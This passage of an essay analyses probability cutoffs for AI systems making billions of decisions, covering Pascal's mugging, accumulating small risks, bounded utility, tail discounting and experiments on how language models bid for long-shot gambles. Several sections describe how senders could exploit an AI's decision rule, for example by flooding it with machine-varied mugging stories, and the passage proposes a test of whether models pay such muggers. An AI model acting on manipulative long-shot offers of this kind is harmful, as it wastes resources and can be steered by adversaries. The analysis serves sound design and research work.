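This is 10 million times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning was wrong. If the developer added a third check, assumed it was independent, and calculated a figure of 10<sup>−20</sup>, the overall probability would still be about 10<sup>−8</sup>, as long as the new check might share the same fault. Different language models often make the same mistakes, so a developer who uses other models as checks can't rule out a shared fault.

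In Rethink Priorities' terms, the 10<sup>−15</sup> is a chance within a model of the world that assumes the checks are independent, and the 1 in 1,000 is a credence that this model is wrong.

How much this matters depends on which kind of cutoff the developer uses. Suppose the risk budget is 1 in 1,000 over 365 billion replies, which gives a volume-relative cutoff of 2.7 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. Under that cutoff, the developer could ignore the danger only if the chance of a shared fault were below about 1 in 6 billion, and nobody could reasonably be that confident in an argument about software. Under the aggregate test, a chance below about 1 in 1,600 would be enough, because sending more replies doesn't make a shared fault more likely.

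Testing could provide that much confidence. If the checks always missed the model's mistakes, 300,000 tests of the whole system would have about a 95% chance of revealing a fatal reply. If none appeared, the probability of such a shared fault would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. But that result would be almost no evidence against a milder fault that raised the probability of a fatal reply to one in a billion. Over the 365 billion replies, the milder fault would still cause about 365 deaths.

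### Rounding down because the evidence is coarse

Nobody can measure such small probabilities well, which might be a reason to give them less influence on decisions. Rethink Priorities defends rounding them down to zero on these grounds. Evidence has a limited resolution, like a ruler marked only in centimetres, with which you can tell that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Evidence may distinguish a 10% chance of rain from a 30% chance, but not 11% from 12%, and it can rarely distinguish one in a billion from one in 2 billion.

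In Monton's version of the argument, you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a mugger will pay you a billion dollars for your wallet. There is also some chance that, if you refuse, a second mugger will pay you 2 billion dollars for it. If you maximise expected value, you would keep your wallet for the second mugger if that chance is above one in 2 billion. You would have to compare two probabilities about which you know almost nothing, and a tiny change in either could reverse your decision. Monton thinks it is better to ignore both.

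This makes the cutoff less arbitrary, because it depends on which probabilities the evidence can tell apart. It also avoids claiming that the rules of rational choice change below some probability. An agent may accept that maximising expected value is correct in principle but be unable to do it with such vague numbers. Rethink Priorities concedes that some arbitrariness remains, since someone still has to decide how unclear the evidence must be before a probability can be ignored.

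The argument shows that an agent may treat probabilities it can't tell apart as equal, but not that it should treat them all as zero. It could instead use the highest probability that fits the evidence, or one in the middle. Rethink Priorities illustrates this problem with many missiles that might each stop an asteroid. Suppose the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of success is between zero and 1 in 900 million. Rounding down to zero then "seems reckless", because wasting a missile is far less serious than losing a chance to save humanity.

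Its best answer is that practical considerations may determine which probability in the range to act on. If erring in one direction would be much worse, an agent should err in the other. Rounding down is more reasonable when remote possibilities count both for and against an action. For example, terrorists might also get the missile and use it to steer an asteroid toward Earth, and nobody can say which possibility is more likely.

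Most accidents that an AI system might cause are more like the simple asteroid case. If a flaw in a medical reply has somewhere between no chance and a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a patient, it usually has no equally vague chance of saving one. Imprecise evidence is then a poor reason to treat the danger as zero, especially if an easy precaution would reduce it.

### Razdan's cutoff

In the unreviewed preprint about AI agents, Razdan sets the cutoff at the chance that the agent's own reasoning has seriously failed. Razdan argues that evidence for anything less likely would be better evidence of such a failure. Designers could estimate the chance of failure from hardware records, error rates in the agent's perception and past attempts to deceive it. The agent would then treat any offer less likely than the cutoff as impossible before calculating anything.

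But the claim about evidence isn't true in general. Suppose an agent has a 10<sup>−10</sup> chance of malfunctioning and reads a randomly drawn 12-digit number. Each number had a probability of 10<sup>−12</sup>, so the result was less likely than a malfunction. The agent should still believe it, because a malfunction would hardly ever produce that particular number. Razdan's argument works better for a mugger's promises, since a faulty or deceived agent might well believe that a stranger has magical powers.

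The proposal also lets a less reliable agent ignore larger risks, although an unreliable agent ought to be more careful. If an agent's chance of a serious failure were 1 in 1,000, it could ignore a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing someone. Razdan replies that realistic catastrophic risks are usually far above the cutoff, but that depends on the agent's chance of failure being as low as 10<sup>−10</sup>, which nobody has shown for a current language model.

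Razdan's conclusion is the opposite of the model-error argument's, though both start from the fact that an agent's reasoning may be wrong. Which is right depends on what the error would do. If the developer is wrong about the two checks, more patients will die, so the possibility of error is a reason to take the danger more seriously. If an agent is wrong to believe a mugger, the mistake makes the mugger's promise look more credible without making it more likely to come true.

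### Can a cutoff set by evidence follow volume?

Razdan's cutoff doesn't depend on the number of decisions, and the preprint leaves risks that build up over long series of decisions to future work.

A cutoff set at the smallest probability the evidence can measure could fall as the number of decisions grows, since a system that makes more decisions also produces more evidence. After N decisions without the harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/N on its probability. A developer could use this limit as the cutoff for the next N decisions. But if the true probability were just below the cutoff, the system would ignore a harm that had about a 95% chance of happening at least once in those decisions.

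The volume-relative cutoff, ε/N, falls at the same rate as the smallest probability that a clean record can rule out, so more use never closes the gap between them. With a budget of 1 in 10,000, that probability is always 30,000 times the cutoff, whether the system has made a million decisions or a trillion. If the cutoff depended only on the evidence, a developer could ignore more dangers by testing less. After only 300 clean tests, it could ignore any danger with a probability below 1%.

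It seems better to base the cutoff on the risk budget and use the evidence to judge whether a harm's probability is below it. When the evidence is too weak to tell, the developer can assume the probability is at the upper limit. This need not be very expensive. After a year of 365 billion decisions without a death, the upper limit implies three expected deaths in the next year, so if a life is valued at $10 million, the developer could justify spending at most $30 million on preventing them. The same caution would be a mistake with Pascal's mugger. Even if a billion muggers had all broken their promises, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in a billion, and the next mugger could still make paying him seem worthwhile by promising a large enough reward.

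## Does a cutoff low enough for billions of decisions still prevent fanaticism?

Strictly speaking, any cutoff above zero prevents fanaticism, because no payoff can make a probability below the cutoff worth pursuing. But a cutoff low enough to count harms that add up over billions of decisions also lets in many of the long shots it was supposed to exclude. Suppose a mugger's claim has a probability of 10<sup>−14</sup>. Someone who used Buffon's cutoff would ignore him. But that probability is more than 36 times the cutoff of 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup> calculated earlier for a year of decisions and a risk budget of 1 in 10,000. A system with that cutoff must consider the claim, and if the mugger promises 10<sup>18</sup> happy days, the expected gain is 10,000 happy days.

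A designer could raise the cutoff by allowing a larger risk budget. To exclude this mugger, the budget would have to be above 0.37% a year for each ignored harm, or about 1.8% at the 5 billion replies a day estimated for ChatGPT. A risk that high might be acceptable for a small financial loss but hardly for a death, and excluding a slightly more credible mugger would require an even larger budget.

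Using the low cutoff only for harms and a higher one for promised benefits doesn't help either, because muggers can make threats. In the version on LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* page, a stranger threatens to simulate and kill a number of people far too large to write out unless he is given five dollars.

A lower cutoff also admits many more rival possibilities. At most 10,000 mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 or more, but over 3.6 quadrillion can each have a probability of 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup> or more. Some will count against paying the mugger, who might use the money to do something terrible. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends three precautions before anyone is swayed by such stakes: a confident lower limit on the probability, an upper limit on the impact, and a search for other hypotheses with a similar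 or greater expected impact. A committee judging a risky physics experiment could do all this, but an AI system could hardly do it for every message.

### Just above the cutoff

Beckstead and Thomas object that an agent with unbounded utility behaves much like a fanatic when probabilities are just above the cutoff, wherever the cutoff is set, as Monton's cutoff illustrated. Lowering the cutoff only means that the agent makes the same sacrifices for a smaller chance of an enormous payoff.

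Near the cutoff, tiny differences in probability also matter more than any difference in value. In one of their examples, one option would create 10<sup>80</sup> lives with a probability just below the cutoff, and another would create a single life with a probability two trillionths of a percent higher, just above the cutoff. An agent who uses tail discounting does not think the first option is better than the second. This is especially awkward when the best available forecasts can be wrong by a factor of 20, because an estimation error could then determine whether the agent gives any weight to 10<sup>80</sup> lives.

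A vague cutoff, an idea Beckstead and Thomas credit to the philosopher Martin Peterson, would reflect that nobody can say exactly which long shots are objectionable. But if the cutoff lies somewhere between 10<sup>−17</sup> and 10<sup>−15</sup>, a claim with a probability of 10<sup>−14</sup> is above that range and still counts. A program also has to do something in borderline cases, so whoever writes it will end up drawing an exact line or having the program choose at random.

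### Smooth discounts

A designer could also avoid a sharp cutoff by giving small probabilities less and less weight as they shrink. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory does this with a function r. A chance p of a payoff with utility u, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p) × u instead of p × u. But if r(p) is above zero for every possible p, and utility has no upper limit, a large enough payoff can still outweigh any certain good. For example, if r squares each probability, the mugger's 10<sup>−14</sup> becomes 10<sup>−28</sup>, and he can offset the change by promising 10<sup>14</sup> times as much utility.

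If the function falls to zero at some probability, that probability is a cutoff, and an option with a probability just above it is still chosen if the promised payoff is big enough. Beckstead and Thomas say that smoothing the function at the cutoff would not change any of their arguments.

Smoothing can also make the accumulation problem worse. Suppose each of a billion decisions has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a death. A system that squares the probability in each decision gives each risk a weight of 10<sup>−18</sup>. The weights add up to a billionth of a death, although the expected number of deaths is one.

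### Bounded utility

If utility is bounded, no outcome can matter more than a fixed amount, so the mugger eventually gains nothing by promising more. The agent therefore needs no cutoff and can count small risks at their full probability in every decision, which is an advantage for a system that makes billions of decisions.

But the limit has to be quite low. Suppose the mugger wants $5 to spare some number of people, his threat has a probability of 10<sup>−14</sup>, and the agent values a life at $10 million. The agent will refuse only if no outcome can be more than 50 million times as bad as one death. A disaster that killed everyone on Earth would then count as no worse than 50 million separate deaths.

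Beckstead and Thomas describe further problems with bounded utility. Suppose 10<sup>10</sup> extra years of happy life would bring you very close to the upper limit, and you can choose between two gambles on a fair coin. The first gives you those 10<sup>10</sup> years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives you 10<sup>80</sup> years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. You could prefer the first gamble, because the extra second of misery would matter more than the extra years. The value of helping people here could also depend on how well things have gone in distant galaxies, since the world might already be close to the limit.

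Bounded utility can even lead an agent to pursue long shots. In another of their cases, the people of a utopia have good evidence that their history was happy too, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. They can choose an option that modestly benefits everyone alive if the accepted history is true, or one that benefits only a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If the accepted history is true, the world is already so close to the upper limit of utility that further benefits hardly count. Bounded utility may therefore require them to choose the second option, even though it almost certainly helps nobody.

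### Small changes in likely outcomes

A mugger can also get around a cutoff by describing the offer differently. Suppose a message says that a $5 donation will raise humanity's chance of surviving the century, currently 50%, by 10<sup>−14</sup>. The probability of survival is far above the cutoff, so a cutoff on the probabilities of outcomes can't exclude it.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that most practical cases involve small changes to probabilities that are already substantial. A voter, for example, slightly raises a candidate's already substantial chance of winning, rather than giving a doomed candidate a tiny chance. Tail discounting ignores only the very best and worst outcomes, so it is just as fanatical as ordinary expected value about a tiny reduction in a 50% risk of extinction. Bounded utility can have the same problem when the future is already likely to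 be very good.

To refuse such offers, an agent has to ignore small differences in probability. Tarsney describes one such rule, quantile discounting. It lines up the outcomes of two options from worst to best and ignores the places where one option does better if those places make up a small enough share of the total. The rule lets an agent refuse this mugger, but Tarsney proves that, under very modest assumptions, any rule that refuses all such offers leads to circular preferences.

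Ignoring small probabilities can lead you to accept a series of trades that together guarantee a loss. For example, a raffle has 1,000 equally likely tickets, and you will receive $1,001 whichever one is drawn. Someone offers to add $1 to your payment for every ticket if you give up $1,001 of the payment for ticket 1, then makes the same offer for ticket 2, and so on. If you ignore differences in probability of 1 in 1,000, you accept every time. After 1,000 trades you have gained $1,000 and lost $1,001 on each ticket, so you will receive $1,000 whichever one is drawn, $1 less than without the trades. Tarsney notes that this problem is closely related to the objection that small risks add up.

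The number of trades needed depends on the cutoff. If a system ignored differences of up to 10<sup>−10</sup>, 10 billion trades would make the loss certain, and a system that makes a billion decisions a day could complete them in ten days. With a cutoff of 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup>, the trades would take about 10,000 years at the same rate. So a volume-relative cutoff protects well against this kind of loss, but it also requires the system to consider the offer to raise humanity's chances by 10<sup>−14</sup>.

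Tarsney suggests that rationality may permit incomplete preferences, which would allow an agent either to take long shots or to refuse them. The agent could treat each choice as a commitment and refuse any trade that would complete a circle. In the raffle, it would make 999 trades and refuse the last. That avoids a guaranteed loss, but the agent would still have a 99.9% chance of receiving $999, $2 less than it started with. An AI system would also need a record of the relevant choices made by all its copies.

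### The mugging as a policy

The aggregate test avoids part of the conflict between accumulation and fanaticism. Suppose the system receives a million requests for $5, all based on the claim that one particular stranger has magical powers. If that claim has a probability of 10<sup>−14</sup>, the total probability is also 10<sup>−14</sup>, because every request depends on the same fact. This is far below a risk budget of 1 in 10,000, so the system may ignore every request. It can still take account of an accident with the same probability per decision if the accident has enough independent chances to happen.

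The result changes if 10<sup>11</sup> messages make separate claims, each with an independent probability of 10<sup>−14</sup> of being true. The probability that at least one is true is then about 1 in 1,000. That is ten times the budget, so the system has to consider paying.

Paying would not obviously be fanatical in this case. Suppose paying a sender whose claim is true would save 100 million lives. Paying all the senders would cost $500 billion and save 100,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $5 million. A government might reasonably pay that much per expected life saved to prevent a disaster that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and people routinely insure against smaller risks.

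But the total cost has grown in proportion to the total chance of success. Each $5 still buys a probability of 10<sup>−14</sup>, and there is a 99.9% chance that the whole $500 billion will achieve nothing. If the promises have no upper limit, the senders can also demand any amount of money. The aggregate test stops the system from giving up everything for a chance of 1 in 100 trillion, but not for a chance of 1 in 1,000. Beckstead and Thomas's objection therefore applies to the whole policy too.

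The test also has the strange result that the value of each payment depends on how many others the system makes. If the system pays 9 billion of these senders, the total probability is 9 in 100,000, which it ignores, so it counts only the cost. If it pays 11 billion, the total rises to 11 in 100,000, which it counts in full.

### Senders who vary their claims

A sender could exploit the aggregate test by inventing new claims. Ten billion stories would reach a budget of 1 in 10,000 if the system gave each new story a probability of 10<sup>−14</sup>. A language model could write them by varying the details, such as replacing a wizard with a visiting alien.

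The system can defend itself by first estimating the total probability that any of the stories is true. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that at least one of the strangers who write to it has world-changing powers. That probability is divided among all their stories, so 10 billion stories have an average probability of 10<sup>−19</sup> each. Sending more stories lowers the average and leaves the total unchanged.

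A cleverer sender might use up the budget with promises of modest benefits and then send a single message promising an astronomical one. Once the total exceeds the budget, the system considers every claim at its real probability, and the last promise can outweigh everything else. To prevent this, the designer could combine the aggregate test with tail discounting, much as Pruss suggests when he applies trimming to whole policies. For each promise, the system would add up only the chances of benefits at least that large. For the largest promise, the total would be 10<sup>−14</sup>, so the system would ignore it. The same method works for threats.

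A developer who grouped all alarming messages together might ignore a genuine warning. A message about a contaminated medicine shouldn't be assigned the same probability as a story about wizards, because medicines are sometimes contaminated and somebody can test the batch.

### Long series of choices

Another argument implies that an AI system would need a cutoff in far fewer cases. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao imagines ten trapped hikers and two rescue plans. One has a 50% chance of saving all ten, and the other will certainly save four. Many people would choose the safe plan for a single rescue, but nearly everyone would prefer the risky plan as a rule for a large number of rescues, because it would almost certainly save more people. Zhao applies the same reasoning to a series of different choices, and concludes that we should nearly always choose the option with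 the highest expected value, as part of the best plan for the whole series. Like Thoma's argument about designers, this one requires the risks to be independent. Zhao also assumes that no single decision has stakes that outweigh all the others, sets aside options that wrongly impose risks on people, and says that the argument doesn't extend to uncertainty about which moral theory is true. If the argument succeeds, an AI system needs no cutoff for ordinary accidents that could happen in any of its billions of decisions. A cutoff would still be useful where Zhao's conditions fail, as with a mugger whose promised reward outweighs everything else, or an improbable moral theory that is true in every decision or in none.

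### Four designs compared

A designer who accepts this division could use separate rules for independent harms and shared facts. The comparison below covers that design and three others, for a system that makes 365 billion decisions a year. All numbers are illustrative.

- With a fixed cutoff, the system ignores anything that has a probability below one in a million in a single decision.
- With the ε/N cutoff, it ignores anything below 2.7 × 10<sup>−16</sup> in a single decision.
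- With the aggregate test, it ignores a harm if the total probability over the year is below 1 in 10,000.
- With separate rules, it counts every ordinary accident at its real probability, but ignores a claim about a shared fact if its credence in that fact is below one in a million.

| Case | Fixed cutoff | ε/N | Aggregate test | Separate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare harmful answer: an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a death in every reply | Ignore | Consider | Consider | Consider |
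| Mugging message: one claim with a probability of 10<sup>−14</sup>, however often people send it | Ignore | Consider | Ignore | Ignore |
| Moral theory with a credence of one in a billion | Ignore | Consider | Ignore | Ignore |
| Single irreversible action: a 1 in 2 million chance of killing 1,000 people | Ignore | Consider | Ignore | Consider |

In these cases, the system ignores everything with the fixed cutoff and nothing with ε/N. Neither cutoff separates the accidents from the mugger.

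Rare harmful answers can be expected to cause about 365 deaths a year, so ignoring them is plainly a mistake. Taking them into account isn't fanatical. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks, and here somebody is almost certain to die. The danger justifies precautions that take little effort, but the system can still answer questions.

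The system considers the mugging message only under ε/N, because the other three designs either have a much higher cutoff or count the shared claim just once. With separate rules, this depends on the system recognising that the message concerns a shared fact. If it mistook the mugger's claim for an ordinary accident, no cutoff would apply.

Even a tiny credence in the earlier moral theory, on which every polite lie is as bad as a killing, may have a large effect if the system considers it. Beckstead and Thomas discuss an agent who ranks options by expected utility, and who prefers one option to another whenever some theory it finds possible favors that option and none opposes it. They show that this agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the utilities that the theories assign. If one of those theories puts no upper limit on value, the sum has no upper limit either, however small the theory's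 weight. A single fanatical theory can therefore make the agent fanatical, even if the agent thinks the theory is very unlikely.

Ignoring the theory avoids this result but violates one of their assumptions. If the other theories rank a letter with a white lie and one without it equally, an agent that takes every possible theory into account would leave out the lie. The system could also leave it out if it used the theories it otherwise ignores to break ties.

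The irreversible action could be opening a valve at a chemical plant for a one-time repair, with a 1 in 2 million chance of releasing a gas that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.0005 lives, or $5,000 at $10 million per life, so the agent should pay an engineer $100 to check the valve if that would remove most of the danger. Under the aggregate test, the agent may skip the check because the total probability is well below the budget. Even a budget of one in a million, which a designer might choose for disasters that kill thousands, would permit this. Under ε/N, the agent considers the danger, but only because N includes the system's billions of unrelated decisions. If the designer counted only exposures, N would be 1 and the agent could ignore the danger.

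This weakness in the aggregate test matters less if other agents make similar repairs. With 1,000 such valves, the total probability would be 1 in 2,000, and every agent would have to consider the danger. But when an action really is unique, nobody can learn from an earlier accident and fix the problem, which seems a good reason to take more care.

Separate rules produce the most sensible results in these four cases, but they are hard to apply. A hidden defect in a model is a shared fact that causes ordinary accidents, so both rules apply to it. If the system's credence in a defect were 1 in 10 million, the rule for shared facts would let it ignore the defect, even if the defect would kill millions of people.

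Counting every ordinary accident at its real probability can also lead to fanaticism again. An accident can't kill more people than are alive, which stops most of these risks from dominating the system's decisions, but an accident that ended humanity would also prevent future lives. Tarsney cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that a future civilisation could support at least 10<sup>52</sup> lives in digital form. If the system accepted that figure, even a 10<sup>−30</sup> change in the risk of extinction would outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth. The designer would have to limit how much such an outcome counts or set a cutoff for accidents as well.

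### How language models respond to long shots

A language model may have its own tendencies even without such a rule. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. When they allowed some randomness in the answers, 26 models named a finite amount, and the median was $10. With the randomness turned off, 25 did so, and the median was $20.

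Many of the models can't have reached these low bids by applying one consistent cutoff, because they bid more for a version of the game that never pays more than the original. The low bids alone would fit a cutoff, since a player who ignored every round of more than ten flips, which together have a probability of about 1 in 1,000, would value the original game at $10. But Huang and colleagues also offered a version limited to 20 tosses, with an expected value of $21. Allowing for some randomness, 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure, although more than half of it comes from prizes that each have a probability below 1 in 1,000. The models more likely calculated the expected value when it was finite and gave a familiar, cautious answer when it was infinite.

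Asking the models to answer as a human would, or training them to follow instructions, often lowered their bids but left most of these patterns unchanged. This is some evidence that a developer can't give a model a reliable cutoff just by telling it to be sensible about risk.

Other experiments have found that many models follow expected value in ordinary gambles. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose 99.2% of the gambles that were worth more in expectation than a sure amount and 2.6% of those that were worth less. The older GPT-4o-mini chose 82.9% of the better gambles and 53.6% of the worse ones. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that as models get larger, the value they place on a lottery comes closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.

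If that trend extended to tiny probabilities, and the models' utilities had no upper limit, more capable models would be more vulnerable to muggers. These results don't establish either condition. A more direct experiment would give a model control of a small budget and send it the same implausible promise many times, multiplying the payoff by a thousand each time. A model with a cutoff should keep refusing, while a fanatical one should eventually pay. The experimenters could then send the offers to many copies of the model to test whether it responds differently when all the offers depend on the same claim.
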